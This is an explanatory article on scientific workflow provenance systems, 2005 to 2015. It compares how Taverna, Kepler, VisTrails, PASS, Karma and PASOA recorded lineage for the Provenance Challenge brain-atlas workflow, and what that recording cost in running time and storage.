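# Scientific workflow provenance systems and why their recorded lineage was rarely used

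## What is workflow provenance, and what was it supposed to do for scientists?

Workflow provenance, which computer scientists also call lineage, is the record of which data, steps and settings led to a given result of a computer analysis. The word "provenance" comes from the art world. Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues explain in *The First Provenance Challenge* that an artwork's provenance is its documented history, which people rely on to judge its authenticity and value. They hoped that a similar history for data would help users judge its quality better.

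Between about 2005 and 2015, research groups built software that kept such records automatically. The best-known systems were Taverna, from the British myGrid project; Kepler, built on a modelling program called Ptolemy II; and VisTrails, from the University of Utah. As late as 2017, Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar remarked in passing in *A survey on provenance* that practical applications had not yet widely adopted provenance research. They knew the field well but had not measured how much scientists used the records.

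### E-science and the scientific workflow

The setting for this work was e-science, a term that John Taylor introduced as head of the UK's research councils. *The UK e-Science Core Programme and the Grid* (Hey and Trefethen, 2002) gives his definition as global collaboration in science and the computing infrastructure that would make it possible. In *UK Grid*, Taylor (2001) put the British programme at £118 million over three years. He listed among the pressures behind it very large collections of primary data and the need for big "in-silico" experiments, which run entirely on computers. Particle physics was the leading example. Hey and Trefethen wrote that each experiment planned for the Large Hadron Collider would involve over 1,000 physicists at more than 100 institutions and produce petabytes of data a year. In a collaboration that large, scientists often look at results that someone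 else computed.

Much scientific computing consisted of chains of programs, each reading files that an earlier one had written. A scientific workflow is such a chain written as a graph of steps that pass data to one another, and a workflow system is the software scientists use to design and run it. In *Scientific Workflows and Provenance*, Cuevas-Vicenttín, Dey and colleagues (2012) summarized what these systems offered with the acronym ASAP: automation, scaling to large jobs, adaptation for reuse, and provenance.

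The older way to automate a chain of programs was a shell script, a text file of commands that the computer executes in order. The organisers of the First Provenance Challenge, a 2006 exercise in which teams recorded the same analysis with their own systems, posted a script of less than a kilobyte that performs a whole brain-imaging analysis. Running it produces a folder of image files. The script lists the commands, but nothing in the folder shows which version of the script ran, which release of the imaging software it called, or whether the scientist later redid one step by hand with another setting. The organisers warned that one sample implementation was a DOS text file, whose extra carriage returns would end up in the filenames on Unix and break the run unless the user stripped them first. A user who stripped them ran a slightly different script from the one posted, and probably kept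 no note of the change.

Typing commands one at a time leaves even less of a record. The problem also grows with the number of runs. A scientist may run one program thousands of times with slightly altered inputs, and Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues point out that nobody can manage the resulting data by hand. A workflow system starts each step and supplies its data, so it can record what it does as it runs.

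### The brain-atlas workflow

The Challenge's analysis makes a good worked example because it is small enough to count. It takes brain scans of four people, averages them into one "atlas" brain, and produces three flat pictures of the result. The scans came from a published study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Each scan consists of two files, the image and a header that describes it, and a fifth scan serves as the reference to which the others are fitted. The Provenance Challenge page sets out five stages, named here by the program that does the work:

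1. align_warp compares a new scan with the reference and works out how to shift and bend it to match. Its output is a set of warp parameters. It runs four times, once per scan.
2. reslice applies the warp parameters and writes a new, aligned version of the scan. It also runs four times.
3. softmean averages the four aligned scans into one atlas image. It runs once.
4. slicer cuts the atlas through its centre along one of the three dimensions, x, y or z. It runs three times.
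5. convert turns each slice into an ordinary picture file, which takes three more runs.

The workflow has 15 steps in total. Teams could replace the programs with dummies that returned ready-made outputs, because the organisers were interested in the record of the processing rather than the brain data.

Prospective provenance describes the steps that are meant to run. For this analysis, it is the workflow itself, with its 15 boxes, the arrows between them, and settings such as the "-m 12" that sets which mathematical model align_warp uses. Retrospective provenance is the record of what happened in a particular run. *New Provenance Queries*, a set of follow-up questions from the Provenance Challenge in October 2006, poses a hypothetical case in which a disk fills up during a run, so softmean writes an empty atlas file and the workflow crashes. The prospective description would be the same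 as for a successful run. Only a retrospective record could explain why the file is empty, and only if the system had recorded that the disk was full.

### The provenance graph and the walk backwards

A retrospective record forms a provenance graph. Its nodes are data items and step executions, and its links show which step used or produced which item. In the Open Provenance Model (OPM), a shared format that grew out of the Challenges, the two basic links are called "used" and "wasGeneratedBy". Both point back in time, from a step to its inputs and from an item to the step that made it. The graph has no loops, because nothing can be among its own causes.

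Leaving parameters aside, the Provenance Challenge table gives 30 data items for the brain atlas: ten input files and 20 files that the steps create. It has 20 "produced" links, one for each created file, and 37 "used" links: 16 for align_warp (four runs with four input files each), four for reslice, eight for softmean, six for slicer and three for convert.

A provenance query is a question about the stored record. The first of the Challenge's nine queries is to find everything that led to Atlas X Graphic, the picture of the slice along the x dimension. A system can answer it by finding the step that produced the picture, then the items that step used, then the steps that produced those items, and so on until only original inputs remain.

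| Step reached, going backwards | Items it used | Steps so far | Items so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start: Atlas X Graphic) | | 0 | 1 |
| convert, one run | Atlas X Slice | 1 | 2 |
| slicer, one run | atlas image and header | 2 | 4 |
| softmean, one run | four aligned images and their headers | 3 | 12 |
| reslice, four runs | four sets of warp parameters | 7 | 16 |
| align_warp, four runs | four new scans and the reference, each with its header | 11 | 26 |

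The answer includes 11 of the 15 steps and 26 of the 30 data items. It leaves out only the slicing and conversion steps along y and z, and the two slices and two pictures they produced, because everything earlier fed into all three pictures.

Finding an item's lineage is a reachability query. If an arrow from *a* to *b* means that *a* depended directly on *b*, the lineage of *x* is the set of all nodes that can be reached from *x* by following arrows. Plain relational queries cannot express this in general because the number of hops is not known in advance. Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues note that databases can compute the answer with simple extensions, such as a recursive clause in SQL.

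The second query is for the same history, excluding everything before the averaging. The walk now stops at softmean, so the answer includes only three steps. The wording leaves open whether the eight aligned files that softmean read belong in the answer, which contains 12 data items if they are included and four if they are not. The third query is for the details of stages 3, 4 and 5. In this workflow, those are the same three steps, softmean, slicer and convert. But the organisers used the word "stage" to describe the diagram, and a system that never stored stage numbers has to identify the steps another way.

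Other queries need more than links. One retrieves every run of align_warp with the setting "-m 12" on a Monday, so the record must include settings and times. Another finds pictures whose input headers contained the entry "global maximum=4095", which is stored inside a data file. A third compares two runs that differ in their final stage, and two more depend on labels a user attached to files by hand.

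Even the word "everything" in the first query has to be limited. On its Provenance Challenge page, the myGrid team restricted the answer to a single workflow run to avoid presenting too many results. The follow-up queries extended beyond a single run. In one, the new scans are outputs of four earlier workflows, and the user also wants those workflows' configuration files. In another, a colleague sent the scans by email, a step that no workflow system would record.

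The example is also incomplete. The table lists only warp parameters as input to reslice, but according to the text beside it, reslice transforms the original scan, so it must read the scan too. The backward walk still finds the scans because align_warp used them. But a provenance graph includes only the inputs and outputs that somebody declared or some program observed, so a user who asked which steps had read Anatomy Image 1 would get align_warp and miss reslice.

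### What the builders promised

By August 2005 there were enough systems for Simmhan, Plale and Gannon to classify them in *A Survey of Data Provenance Techniques*, partly by their reasons for recording provenance. The most common reason is to reproduce results. Zhao, Goble and colleagues (2004), in *Semantically linking and browsing provenance logs for e-science*, wrote that data lose value when other scientists cannot identify their origin, and that provenance would help scientists repeat experiments, keep track of versions and verify results. Moreau and colleagues reported a view in the scientific computing community that workflow systems would have to track provenance for results to be reproducible. The follow-up queries show how much information that could require. Five years after the run, the image software and its file formats have changed, and the person who ran the workflow has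 left research. Somebody now needs to know which version of the software can still read the header files. The graph of 57 links does not contain that information unless the system also recorded software versions.

The second promise was that provenance would help scientists judge data quality, which requires less of the record than the first. A neuroscientist who doubts the atlas can look up which scans went into it and how they were aligned, without rerunning anything. *Karma2*, a paper on a provenance system for workflows built from web services, describes the record as valuable for showing the origin and quality of a derived piece of data. Moreau (2010), in *The Foundations for Provenance on the Web*, still put verifying data and inferring their quality first in his case for provenance.

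*Karma2* also promised to help diagnose problems in a particular run. For this, scientists can follow the graph's links both backwards and forwards. If Anatomy Image 3 turns out to be a bad scan, following the links forwards from it leads to nine of the 15 steps and 11 files, including all three finished pictures, so the scientist knows what to discard and what to keep. The graph would miss some errors, though. In one of the Provenance Challenge follow-up queries, an unrelated workflow accidentally alters a file of warp parameters after align_warp has written it and before reslice reads it. A system that monitors only its own steps would record a normal run.

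That query is close to an audit, in which an outsider checks what happened to the data and who was involved. The user with the emailed scans has the same need, to know who sent the archive and when the sender put the images into it. The early case for using provenance to credit scientific work was weaker. Zhao and colleagues counted scientists among the things provenance describes, and one follow-up query retrieves the name of the person who ran the workflow, but neither explains how recording a name would lead to recognition. A later paper on querying large parallel computations, *MTCProv*, lists both audit trails and attribution as established applications.

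These promised uses have different readers. Someone looking for an error may well have run the workflow an hour ago and still remember most of the details. Someone reading an audit trail was not involved in the original run, and neither, usually, was a scientist trying to reproduce a published result, perhaps years later. Herschel and colleagues later drew this distinction when they classified uses of provenance by who produces the record and who consumes it.

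Four computer scientists at Southampton and Chicago defined the Challenge, and other provenance researchers reviewed it. The nine queries are therefore good evidence of what builders expected scientists to ask, but weak evidence of scientists' actual questions. One entrant was the Harvard group behind PASS, a storage system that collects provenance automatically and was intended for scientists. The group reported in *PASSing the provenance challenge* (Holland, Seltzer and colleagues, 2008) that it had concentrated on collecting and storing the records before the Challenge.

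### Timeline, 2005 to 2015

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | Simmhan and colleagues publish their survey of provenance techniques. |
| 2005–2006 | The Harvard group builds its first PASS prototype. |
| 3–5 May 2006 | Some 50 people meet in Chicago for the International Provenance and Annotation Workshop, where the idea of a Challenge takes hold. |
| 19 June 2006 | The organisers publish the brain-atlas workflow and its nine queries. |
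| 13–14 September 2006 | The First Provenance Challenge ends with a workshop in Washington, DC. The preprint counts 17 teams; the version that Moreau and colleagues published in 2008 counts 16. |
| 2007 | Work begins on the Open Provenance Model. |
| 2011 | The series of Provenance Challenges comes to an end. |
| July 2012 | myExperiment, a website for sharing workflows, holds over 2,000 of them, according to Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues. |
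| 2013 | The World Wide Web Consortium publishes PROV, the family of web standards that succeeds the Open Provenance Model. |
| 2014–2015 | Researchers release tools that record provenance from ordinary scripts, without a workflow system. |

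## How did Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails record a run?

All three workflow systems recorded their own runs, but they focused on different things. Taverna mainly recorded data items and the links between them. Kepler recorded a list of events during the run. VisTrails kept a user's edits to the workflow, plus a fairly thin log of the runs. These choices affected which questions a scientist could ask afterwards and, in Kepler's case, whether the answers were right.

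### Taverna: data items and what they came from

Taverna's main users were biologists whose analyses called web services, which are programs that run on remote servers and answer requests over the internet. A Taverna workflow consists of steps, called "processors", and arrows that carry data from one processor's output port to another's input port. It has almost no control structures. Each processor runs when its inputs have arrived, so the flow of data determines the order of the steps.

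The myGrid team showed on its Provenance Challenge page what Taverna stored in 2006. Each time a workflow step ran, Taverna recorded an identifier, the start time, the service it called, and the identifiers of the data it read and wrote. It gave every output a new identifier and linked it to the inputs it came from. Taverna wrote these records in RDF, a web format that breaks information into three-part statements, such as "item B, derived from, item A". It kept the data values in a separate store.

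This separation made it harder to compare runs. If the same step produced the same value in two runs, that value had two identifiers. The team had to match equivalent items before it could find the real differences.

Taverna stored only direct links, so the team's program had to follow them backwards from Atlas X Graphic to find everything that led to it. The program returned 27 data items, which matches the 25 files that led to the graphic plus two settings, which Taverna treated as data. The program also returned 23 firings, although only 11 steps lie on that path in the Challenge's diagram, and the team did not explain the difference.

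Taverna could also repeat a step without anyone drawing a loop. If a processor took a single item but received a list, Taverna ran it once for each element, which its developers called implicit iteration. The myGrid team did not use this feature in its first brain-atlas workflow. It drew separate copies of the repeated steps, and noted that real workflows might pass thousands of inputs to one service.

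The University of Manchester's *Provenance Challenge* entry from 2009, by Paolo Missier, shows how Taverna 2.1 recorded iteration. The workflow loaded astronomical data into a database. One processor took a single file name as input but received a list of three, so it fired three times, and Taverna labelled the firings [0], [1] and [2]. For nested lists, the label became a path. These labels let a user query one element of a result and get only the file it came from.

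A query in this version specifies a target and a selection. The target is an output port, optionally with an index. The selection is the set of processors whose inputs and outputs should appear in the answer. When Missier asked for the lineage of element 2 at the loading step, the answer contained one data file, the third in the list. Taverna skipped processors outside the selection, which kept the answer short.

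Missier wrote that Taverna also relied on the structure of the workflow definition to answer queries efficiently. Following the stored trace backwards means reading it one link at a time. The definition already contains every connection between ports, so Taverna can use it to find the route from the target to a selected processor and carry the index along it. Taverna then needs to fetch only the matching records from the trace.

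Suppose a list of 1,000 scans goes through align_warp and reslice, and a user wants to know which scan led to the aligned image with index 613. The workflow definition shows that reslice gets its warp parameters from align_warp and that both steps run once per element, so Taverna can look up the align_warp firing with index 613 directly. The index doesn't help after softmean, because that step combines the whole list into one atlas, which depends on all 1,000 scans.

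Taverna treated errors as data, so a failed processor output an error value with its own identifier. Later processors that received this value passed it on without executing. The workflow therefore ran to its end, and a user could trace an error in the final output back to the step where it began.

Taverna's main limit was that it could trace only dependencies that passed through the workflow. One of the 2009 queries was for the operations strictly necessary for a database table to contain a particular value. Missier explained that Taverna could give only a simple answer, because it worked from the data links in the workflow. If one service writes to a database and another reads from it, Taverna records no link between them unless the workflow also passes something from the first to the second.

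### Kepler: events and the rules of firing

Kepler's steps are "actors", which pass pieces of data called tokens through channels. A separate component, the director, determines when each actor fires, so the same diagram can run in different ways. Under a simple director, each actor fires once, after the actors before it have finished. Under a process-network director, all the actors run at the same time. Each one reads tokens as they arrive and may read any number before it writes something.

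Recorders for Kepler used the events that its engine emits during a run. *IPAW Provenance Challenge*, by Schuchardt, Stephan and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a listener they added for the First Provenance Challenge. A listener is code that receives each event without changing how the workflow runs. The events included the start and end of the run, errors, the firing of an actor and the sending of a token. The listener turned them into RDF statements and saved the data files in a provenance store. The group used stand-ins for the imaging programs, so its entry tested only the recording.

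The Kepler project also developed its own recorder. Altintas, Barney and Jaeger-Frank (2006) presented work on it in *Provenance Collection Support in the Kepler Scientific Workflow System*. An early design wrote text, HTML or XML files to a folder on the user's computer, and its database option was still incomplete.

By 2015 the database was standard. The module that Kepler (2015) documented recorded every run by default, unless the user switched it off, and wrote the following:

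1. At the start of a run, it stored the user, the machine, the parameter values, a copy of the workflow and a list of the Kepler modules in use.
2. When an actor fired, it added a row with the start and end times.
3. When the actor read or wrote a token, it added another row with the time, the port and the firing. Each "read" row pointed to the "write" row that had created the token.
4. It stored the token's value and, if the token was a file name, the file's contents too, provided that the file was below a size limit.

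Users could query these tables in SQL or through a Java interface. The manual's five worked examples retrieve workflow names, run numbers, the data passed between actors, a workflow definition and parameter values. None traces a result back to its inputs. The module worked with only three kinds of director, so it did not record workflows that used Kepler's other directors, such as the one for continuous-time simulation.

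These tables hold enough to trace backwards from a result in the usual way. But the trace is reliable only if an output depends on exactly what the actor read in the same firing, which is not true of many streaming workflows.

*A Model for User-Oriented Data Provenance in Pipelined Scientific Workflows*, by Bowers, McPhillips and colleagues (2006), addressed the problem that an actor's output can depend on data it read in earlier firings. In one example, an actor reads temperatures and, after each one, writes the average for the day so far. The 24th average depends on all 24 readings, although the actor read only one of them in that firing. The actor clears its memory at midnight, so the 25th average depends only on the 25th reading.

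Their model adds a third kind of event to reads and writes. A state reset marks the moment when an actor discards what it has read. The log for the temperature example looks like this:

| Event | Token | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| reset | | 1 |
| read | reading 1 | 1 |
| write | average 1 | 1 |
| read | reading 2 | 2 |
| write | average 2 | 2 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| read | reading 24 | 24 |
| write | average 24 | 24 |
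| reset | | 25 |
| read | reading 25 | 25 |
| write | average 25 | 25 |

Under the dependency rule, a token *x* that an actor wrote in firing *i* depends on a token *y* that it read in firing *j* if *b* ≤ *j* ≤ *i* < *e*, where *b* and *e* are the firing numbers at two consecutive resets. For average 24, *b* is 1 and *e* is 25, so the rule returns readings 1 to 24. For average 25, *b* is 25, so it returns only reading 25.

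Without resets, a recorder can't determine which reads an output depends on. Linking each output only to reads in the same firing misses 23 of the 24 readings behind the 24th average, while linking it to everything the actor has ever read adds 24 false dependencies to the 25th.

Other actors need resets in other places. One filter reads six protein structures and passes on three. It resets after each structure, so that a structure it keeps does not appear to depend on one it threw away. A program that searches for evolutionary trees may run in a loop, using the same input matrix each time with a new random seed. It resets before each round and then records that it has read the matrix again, so each tree is linked to the right seed. An actor that slides a five-item window along a protein resets after every output and records four of the five items again. These repeated records make the log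 long, and Bowers and colleagues considered adding a "forget" event to shorten it.

In the main example, a single run processes three independent sets of DNA sequences, 18 sequences in total. One actor aligns each set, a second refines the alignment, a third infers possible evolutionary trees and a fourth combines them into a consensus tree. The last set has only two sequences, but without resets its alignment would appear to depend on all 18.

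With resets, Bowers and colleagues could ask which sequences had led to no consensus tree, and the query returned two. Another query showed that they had dropped out at the actor that refines alignments. The loss was harmless, since two species are too few for an informative tree, but the same queries would also help someone whose data had disappeared because of a mistake.

Kepler can log reads and writes automatically, but each actor has to signal its resets, because only the actor's code determines when it begins an independent task. If the programmer leaves the reset out, the log looks complete but gives wrong lineage. The 2006 model was a prototype in the programming language Prolog, and its developers still had to build it into Kepler. The Kepler tables documented in 2015 have no reset event, so a user would have to know how each actor handled its memory to interpret them correctly.

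*Provenance in collection-oriented scientific workflows*, by Bowers, McPhillips and Ludäscher, describes a related design that ran inside Kepler. The design grouped data into collections, recorded what each new item or collection depended on, and sent these records along in the data stream.

### VisTrails: every edit to the workflow

VisTrails began as a tool for exploring data through visualization. Its users keep changing a workflow until the picture is useful, and may later want to know how an earlier picture differed. VisTrails therefore records each edit as an action, such as adding a step, deleting one or setting a parameter.

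*Tackling the Provenance Challenge One Layer at a Time* (Scheidegger, Koop and colleagues, 2007) describes how these actions form a version tree. Each node is a version of the workflow, and each link is the change that turned one version into another. Suppose a user builds the brain-atlas workflow, tries a different warp setting, dislikes the result, then goes back to the original and replaces convert with two other programs. The tree branches at the original version and keeps both attempts. VisTrails stores the actions instead of a full copy of each version, which takes much less space, and rebuilds a version by replaying the actions that lead to it from the root.

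VisTrails did not record runs until 2006. Its team had concentrated on workflow design and added an execution log because some of the Challenge's queries required one. The log stored which machine ran a workflow or step, how long it took and any metadata it produced. VisTrails first kept the log in a separate database and later moved it into the same file as the version tree. A sample program in VisTrails' *Accessing the Execution Log* prints the workflow version, the start and end times and the steps that ran.

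Scheidegger and colleagues divided the VisTrails record into three layers: the evolution of the workflow, the individual workflow versions and their executions. An entry in the execution log points to a version instead of repeating its steps and settings. This avoids duplication, but the log is of little use without the version tree. To export a run in the Open Provenance Model, VisTrails' *Provenance Challenge* entry had to combine the log with the workflow definition and the registry of available steps.

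The query language follows the same three layers. To find what led to Atlas X Graphic, VisTrails looks for a step that saves a file with the right name and uses the log, its retrospective provenance, only to check whether that step ran. It then returns all the steps upstream of it in the workflow, which is the prospective provenance. This works well as long as the programs do what the workflow shows.

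The VisTrails team found that a brain-imaging program given a header file would also open the image file with the same name, even though the call did not include that file. The programs also created temporary files that appeared nowhere in the workflow. VisTrails recorded none of this. It did not keep intermediate data either, so for the query about averaged images, the team returned the part of the workflow that could produce them again. The user could add a step to save them on the next run.

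VisTrails was the best of the three at displaying query results. It highlighted matching versions in the version tree and matching steps in the workflow diagram, and users could click on a step to see its log. To compare two versions, users dragged one onto the other, and colours marked the steps that existed in only one version and those whose parameters differed. Later releases also had query by example. Users drew part of a workflow in an editor like the one for building workflows, and VisTrails found the versions that contained it.

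### One alignment in three records

The align_warp step, run with the setting "-m 12", makes the differences easier to see. This is what the 2006 entries kept for one firing:

| | Taverna | Kepler, with the Pacific Northwest recorder | VisTrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firing | an entry with a start time and the service it called | an entry with start and finish times | a log entry attached to a workflow version |
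| The new scan | an identifier, with the value in a separate store | a reference to the file, with a copy in the provenance store | a file step in the workflow version |
| "-m 12" | an input item with a label that the team added | a named parameter of the actor | a parameter in the workflow version |
| The warp parameters | a new identifier with links to the inputs | an output with a link to the firing | no stored data |

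The Challenge's fourth query was to find every execution of align_warp with the setting "-m 12" on a Monday, and each system needed a different method. The myGrid team first found the two workflow runs that had started on a Monday, then found the four align_warp executions in each whose input had the label "twelfth order". This method required somebody to write that label. Schuchardt and colleagues searched for parameters with the value "-m 12", followed links from them to the executions and then filtered by day. They used Thursday instead of Monday because of when they had run the workflow. In VisTrails, the setting came from the workflow definition and the day from the log.

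If a scientist lost the warp file, Schuchardt and colleagues would still have a copy, and so would Taverna as long as its data store survived. A VisTrails user would need a working copy of align_warp to recreate the file. But if the scientist wanted to know which other settings a colleague had considered before choosing 12, the VisTrails version tree would be the best place to look, because it includes versions that nobody ever ran. Kepler's 2015 tables also recorded changes to parameters, but did not yet record when a user added or removed an actor.

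### Recording messages between services

Workflow systems could not record much about what happened on other people's servers. Two projects moved the capture point to the service calls themselves.

*Karma2* describes a recorder that collects small notices about what happened during a run, which the paper calls provenance activities. In its publish-subscribe design, programs send notices to a shared channel without needing to know who will read them. A separate program can then combine the notices into a provenance graph. According to *Karma2*, the graph can span several workflows, so a user can follow a data item from the workflow that produced it into the next one.

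PASOA, a project with a team at Southampton, went further in separating the recorder from any particular workflow system. Its designers gathered requirements from bioinformatics, particle physics, medicine and chemistry. The architecture in Southampton's *Provenance Challenge* entry was meant to work with web services, grid software or standalone programs. Each component documented its own part of the process, including the messages it exchanged and how its outputs related to its inputs. The PASOA team used "provenance" only for the answer to a query over this documentation.

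If align_warp ran as a web service at another university, PASOA would let the caller and the service each record the message that carried the scan. An auditor could compare the two records and read the service's own statement of how it made the warp parameters. Taverna would have only the request and the reply.

This approach requires someone to add recording code to the service or to the software that carries its messages, and *Karma2* lists the burden on service authors among the problems its design is meant to reduce. The record also contains only what the participants report. If align_warp read a local configuration file without reporting it, neither Karma nor PASOA would have a link to that file.

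### Recording in the operating system

PASS, the Harvard storage system, recorded lineage without the programs having to report it. Its first version extended the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that manages running programs and their access to files. The PASS team ran the Challenge's shell script without a workflow system. Their only change was to remove extra carriage returns from the script, and the program that removed them appears in the lineage PASS recorded.

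For each running program, PASS stored its name, its arguments, the files it read and wrote, and the environment settings it inherited when it started. The entry for the convert step that made Atlas X Graphic lists 19 inputs. One is the atlas slice, and most of the rest are software libraries and system files. The entry also gives the exact Linux kernel version and 22 environment settings, including the name of the user's printer.

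Some of this could be very valuable to scientists who cannot reproduce a picture. They may well need to know which image library the convert program loaded, and none of the three workflow records would list it. But the full answer to "what led to Atlas X Graphic?" was about 5 megabytes long. It included how the brain-imaging programs were compiled, because the team had done that on the same PASS volume. The team could also draw the results as diagrams, but found them usually too large to use.

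PASS had no concept of a workflow stage either. When the Challenge's third query asked for the details of stages 3, 4 and 5, the team had to reuse the second query, which stopped at softmean. To find "-m 12", the team searched the text of each command, which worked because the setting happened to be a command-line argument. The search returned eight align_warp runs, four from the original workflow and four from a variant.

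PASS was also limited to the storage it controlled. The team had not installed the operating system on a PASS volume, so PASS could list a library's name but not its history. ES3, which James Frew, Dominic Metzger and Peter Slaughter entered in the Provenance Challenge, also recorded at the operating system level. Scheidegger and colleagues acknowledged that both systems could detect the temporary files that VisTrails missed, but added that such systems depend on a particular operating system and need configuring on each machine.

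Operating-system capture also brings back the problem that Bowers and colleagues found in Kepler. The kernel can record which files a program opened, but not what the program did with them in memory. If one long-running program aligns 1,000 scans, the kernel's record can't reliably show which scan produced which aligned image.

The table below applies the three capture points to some awkward cases, several from the Provenance Challenge. The entries follow from how the recorders work, not from a test.

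| Case | Workflow system | Service messages | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| reslice opens a scan that the workflow does not list as its input | missed | missed, unless the service reports it | recorded |
| An unrelated program changes a warp file between two steps | missed | missed, unless that program also reports | recorded, if it happens on a monitored volume |
| align_warp runs on a remote server | request and reply only | recorded, if the server's owner has added reporting | missed, unless the server has its own recorder |
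| One program aligns 1,000 scans | linked scan by scan, if each has its own firing | linked scan by scan, if the program reports each one | later images may appear to depend on all earlier scans |
| A user tries out a setting but never runs it | recorded by VisTrails | missed | missed |
| A colleague sends the scans by email | missed | missed | the mail program appears as the source, but not the sender |

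## What did recording cost in time, storage and labour?

Every recorder has some capture overhead, which is the extra running time, storage and human work that recording requires. PASS, for example, recorded files and libraries that the workflow systems missed, but it did extra work whenever a program started or accessed a file. Developers often measured running time and storage, but they usually described the human work without counting the hours.

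### Running time

The Harvard team tested PASS in 2006 by running the same jobs on its modified version of Linux and on an ordinary one, and ran similar tests on a second version of PASS in 2009. Crawl, Wang and Altintas measured Kepler workflows running on Hadoop, software that splits a job across many machines, in *Provenance for MapReduce-based Data-Intensive Workflows* (2011). The table shows how much time recording added. BLAST is a widely used program that looks for similarities between biological sequences.

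| Recorder | Workload | Baseline | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, 2006 | create 2,500 files of 4 KB each | ordinary Linux | 232% (0.91 to 3.02 seconds) |
| PASS, 2006 | write one 100 MB file in sequence | ordinary Linux | 15% (6.16 to 7.11 seconds) |
| PASS, 2006 | compile the Linux kernel | ordinary Linux | 10.5% (2,227 to 2,461 seconds) |
| PASS, 2006 | compare two bacteria's proteins with BLAST | ordinary Linux | 2% (309 to 315 seconds) |
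| PASS, 2009 | apply a series of patches to the kernel's source code | ordinary Linux | 23% (614 to 756 seconds) |
| PASS, 2009 | compare proteins with BLAST | ordinary Linux | 0.7% (69 to 69.5 seconds) |
| PASS and Kepler together, 2009 | extract and reformat values from a table | ordinary Linux | 1.4% (1,246 to 1,264 seconds) |
| Kepler on Hadoop, 2011 | count the words in up to 1,175 text files | same workflow, recording off | about 150% |
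| Kepler on Hadoop, 2011 | search a 20 GB database with BLAST | same workflow, recording off | about 3% |

Recording slows workloads most when they consist of many tiny operations. In the small-file test, PASS added just over two seconds for 2,500 new files, or less than a millisecond per file. That more than tripled the running time, because creating a small file takes even less time than recording it. BLAST reads a few files and then computes for minutes or hours, so there is little to record.

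As a rough rule, if recording one event takes *c* seconds and the program does *w* seconds of useful work per event, recording increases the running time by a fraction *c*/*w*. In the small-file test, *c* was about 0.84 milliseconds and *w* about 0.36 milliseconds, which gives the 232% in the table. The rule leaves out competition for the disk. The patching job in the 2009 test created, merged and renamed many temporary files, and the recorder's writes forced the disk to keep moving between locations. Recording added 23% to the job's running time even though the records took up little space.

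Crawl and colleagues attributed the difference between their two workflows to the larger input of the word count. But BLAST also read a 20 GB reference database, for which the recorder stored only the path. The number of recorded dependencies, meaning links between a data item and a step that read or wrote it, differed far more. The largest word count produced 16.3 million and the BLAST workflow 4,493, although BLAST ran much longer. Kepler already wrote its records in batches in the background, so the workflow did not have to wait for each one. Adding machines made both workflows faster but did not reduce the relative overhead of recording.

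Recording by message took a similar amount of time per event. In *Performance Evaluation of the Karma Provenance Framework for Scientific Workflows*, Simmhan, Plale and colleagues tested a service that took ten data items, returned ten and did no computation. Karma needed about 74 milliseconds to record each call, even with over 1.5 million notices already in its database. That would add about 7% to the running time of a one-second service and about 0.01% to that of a ten-minute one.

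Karma slowed down when many workflows reported at once. Recording a ten-service workflow took less than two seconds on average with eight running in parallel, but 18 seconds with 36. PReServ, the record store from the Southampton group behind PASOA, took 56 seconds under the same load, although it was faster than Karma in some of the smaller tests.

Simmhan and colleagues also simulated a storm-forecasting workflow. They left out the forecasting computation because it would have occupied 320 machines for a week, and because competition for the disks made a trial run too variable to measure the overhead. Their figures therefore show how long recording takes, but not what share it would add to the running time of a real forecast. *MTCProv* found similar variation with Swift, a language for running many tasks in parallel. The paper reports that recording had a negligible effect on running time,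 and that a few scripts finished sooner with it switched on.

Some scientific workflows consist of many small steps. Groth, Miles and colleagues (2005), in *Recording and using provenance in a protein compressibility experiment*, used one to work out what scientists would need from a provenance system. According to *Provenance-Aware Bioinformatics Application*, the workflow compresses a sample of protein sequence, measures the result and collects the sizes in a table. It repeats this on enough shuffled sequences to estimate a standard deviation. Recording each compression separately would add more overhead than keeping one record for a whole batch, but would let a scientist trace an odd measurement to a particular sample.

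The percentages in the table are not comparable across recorders, because each team chose its own workloads and machines. The developers also ran most of these tests on their own systems. In *UTPB*, Chebotko, De Hoyos and colleagues pointed out that the Provenance Challenges had not tested how systems coped with large amounts of provenance, and that the few published comparisons used improvised benchmarks or ones from other fields. Still, the overhead was 3% or less in three separate BLAST tests, on two versions of PASS and on Kepler.

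### Storage

The PASS team's answer to the Challenge's first query took up about 5 MB, while a plain list of the brain-atlas graph's 45 nodes and 57 links would fit in a few kilobytes. The answer includes system libraries and compilation steps, and it repeats the environment settings and the list of loaded kernel modules for each process. It was this large even though the team had removed some settings to shorten it and its query tool had left out file versions that added nothing to the flow of data.

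The 5 MB describes a printed answer and overstates what PASS needed on disk. PASS stored each distinct command line or set of environment settings once and referred to it by number. Its storage costs look moderate beside the data it tracked:

| Recorder | Workload | Data | Record | Record as a share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, 2006 | kernel compilation | 399 MB | 44 MB | 11% |
| PASS, 2009 | kernel compilation | 1,288 MB | 237 MB, including indexes | 18% |
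| PASS, 2009 | BLAST | 5.6 MB | 0.2 MB, including indexes | 4% |
| Kepler on Hadoop, 2011 | word count | 300 MB of input | 1,494 MB, without indexes | 498% |
| Kepler on Hadoop, 2011 | BLAST | 2.6 MB of input | 3.2 MB, without indexes | 123% |

PASS recorded whole files and processes, while Kepler recorded individual data items inside a job. In the word count job, Kepler tracked words and their counts. The record grew by about 92 bytes per dependency at all three input sizes that Crawl and colleagues tested, even though they removed duplicate values and compressed the rest. From this record, a user could find out how often a word appeared in each document, which the workflow's final totals do not show.

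The 3.2 MB BLAST record is negligible next to the 20 GB reference database, and it looks large only because the comparison leaves that database out. Indexes can take more space than the records themselves. In the 2009 kernel test, the PASS records took 89 MB, and the indexes that made them quick to search added 148 MB.

The way a system stores its records also greatly affects how much space they take. For 16 storm-forecasting workflows running in parallel, Karma used 700 MB and PReServ 8 GB. PReServ could not complete the test with 20 workflows because it filled its disk.

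Provenance records can also remain after the data is deleted. When the PASS team deleted all the files in its small-file test, the ordinary system was left with 24 KB and PASS with almost 3.5 MB. The team didn't want to discard a deleted file's history automatically, because an important surviving file might have come from it. It expected pruning to be easy for deleted files with no descendants and thought compressing long chains of records might shorten other histories, but the 2006 version did no pruning. Repeated work also enlarged the record, which grew from 44 to 61 MB when the team appended a comment to half the files in the kernel's source tree and recompiled it.

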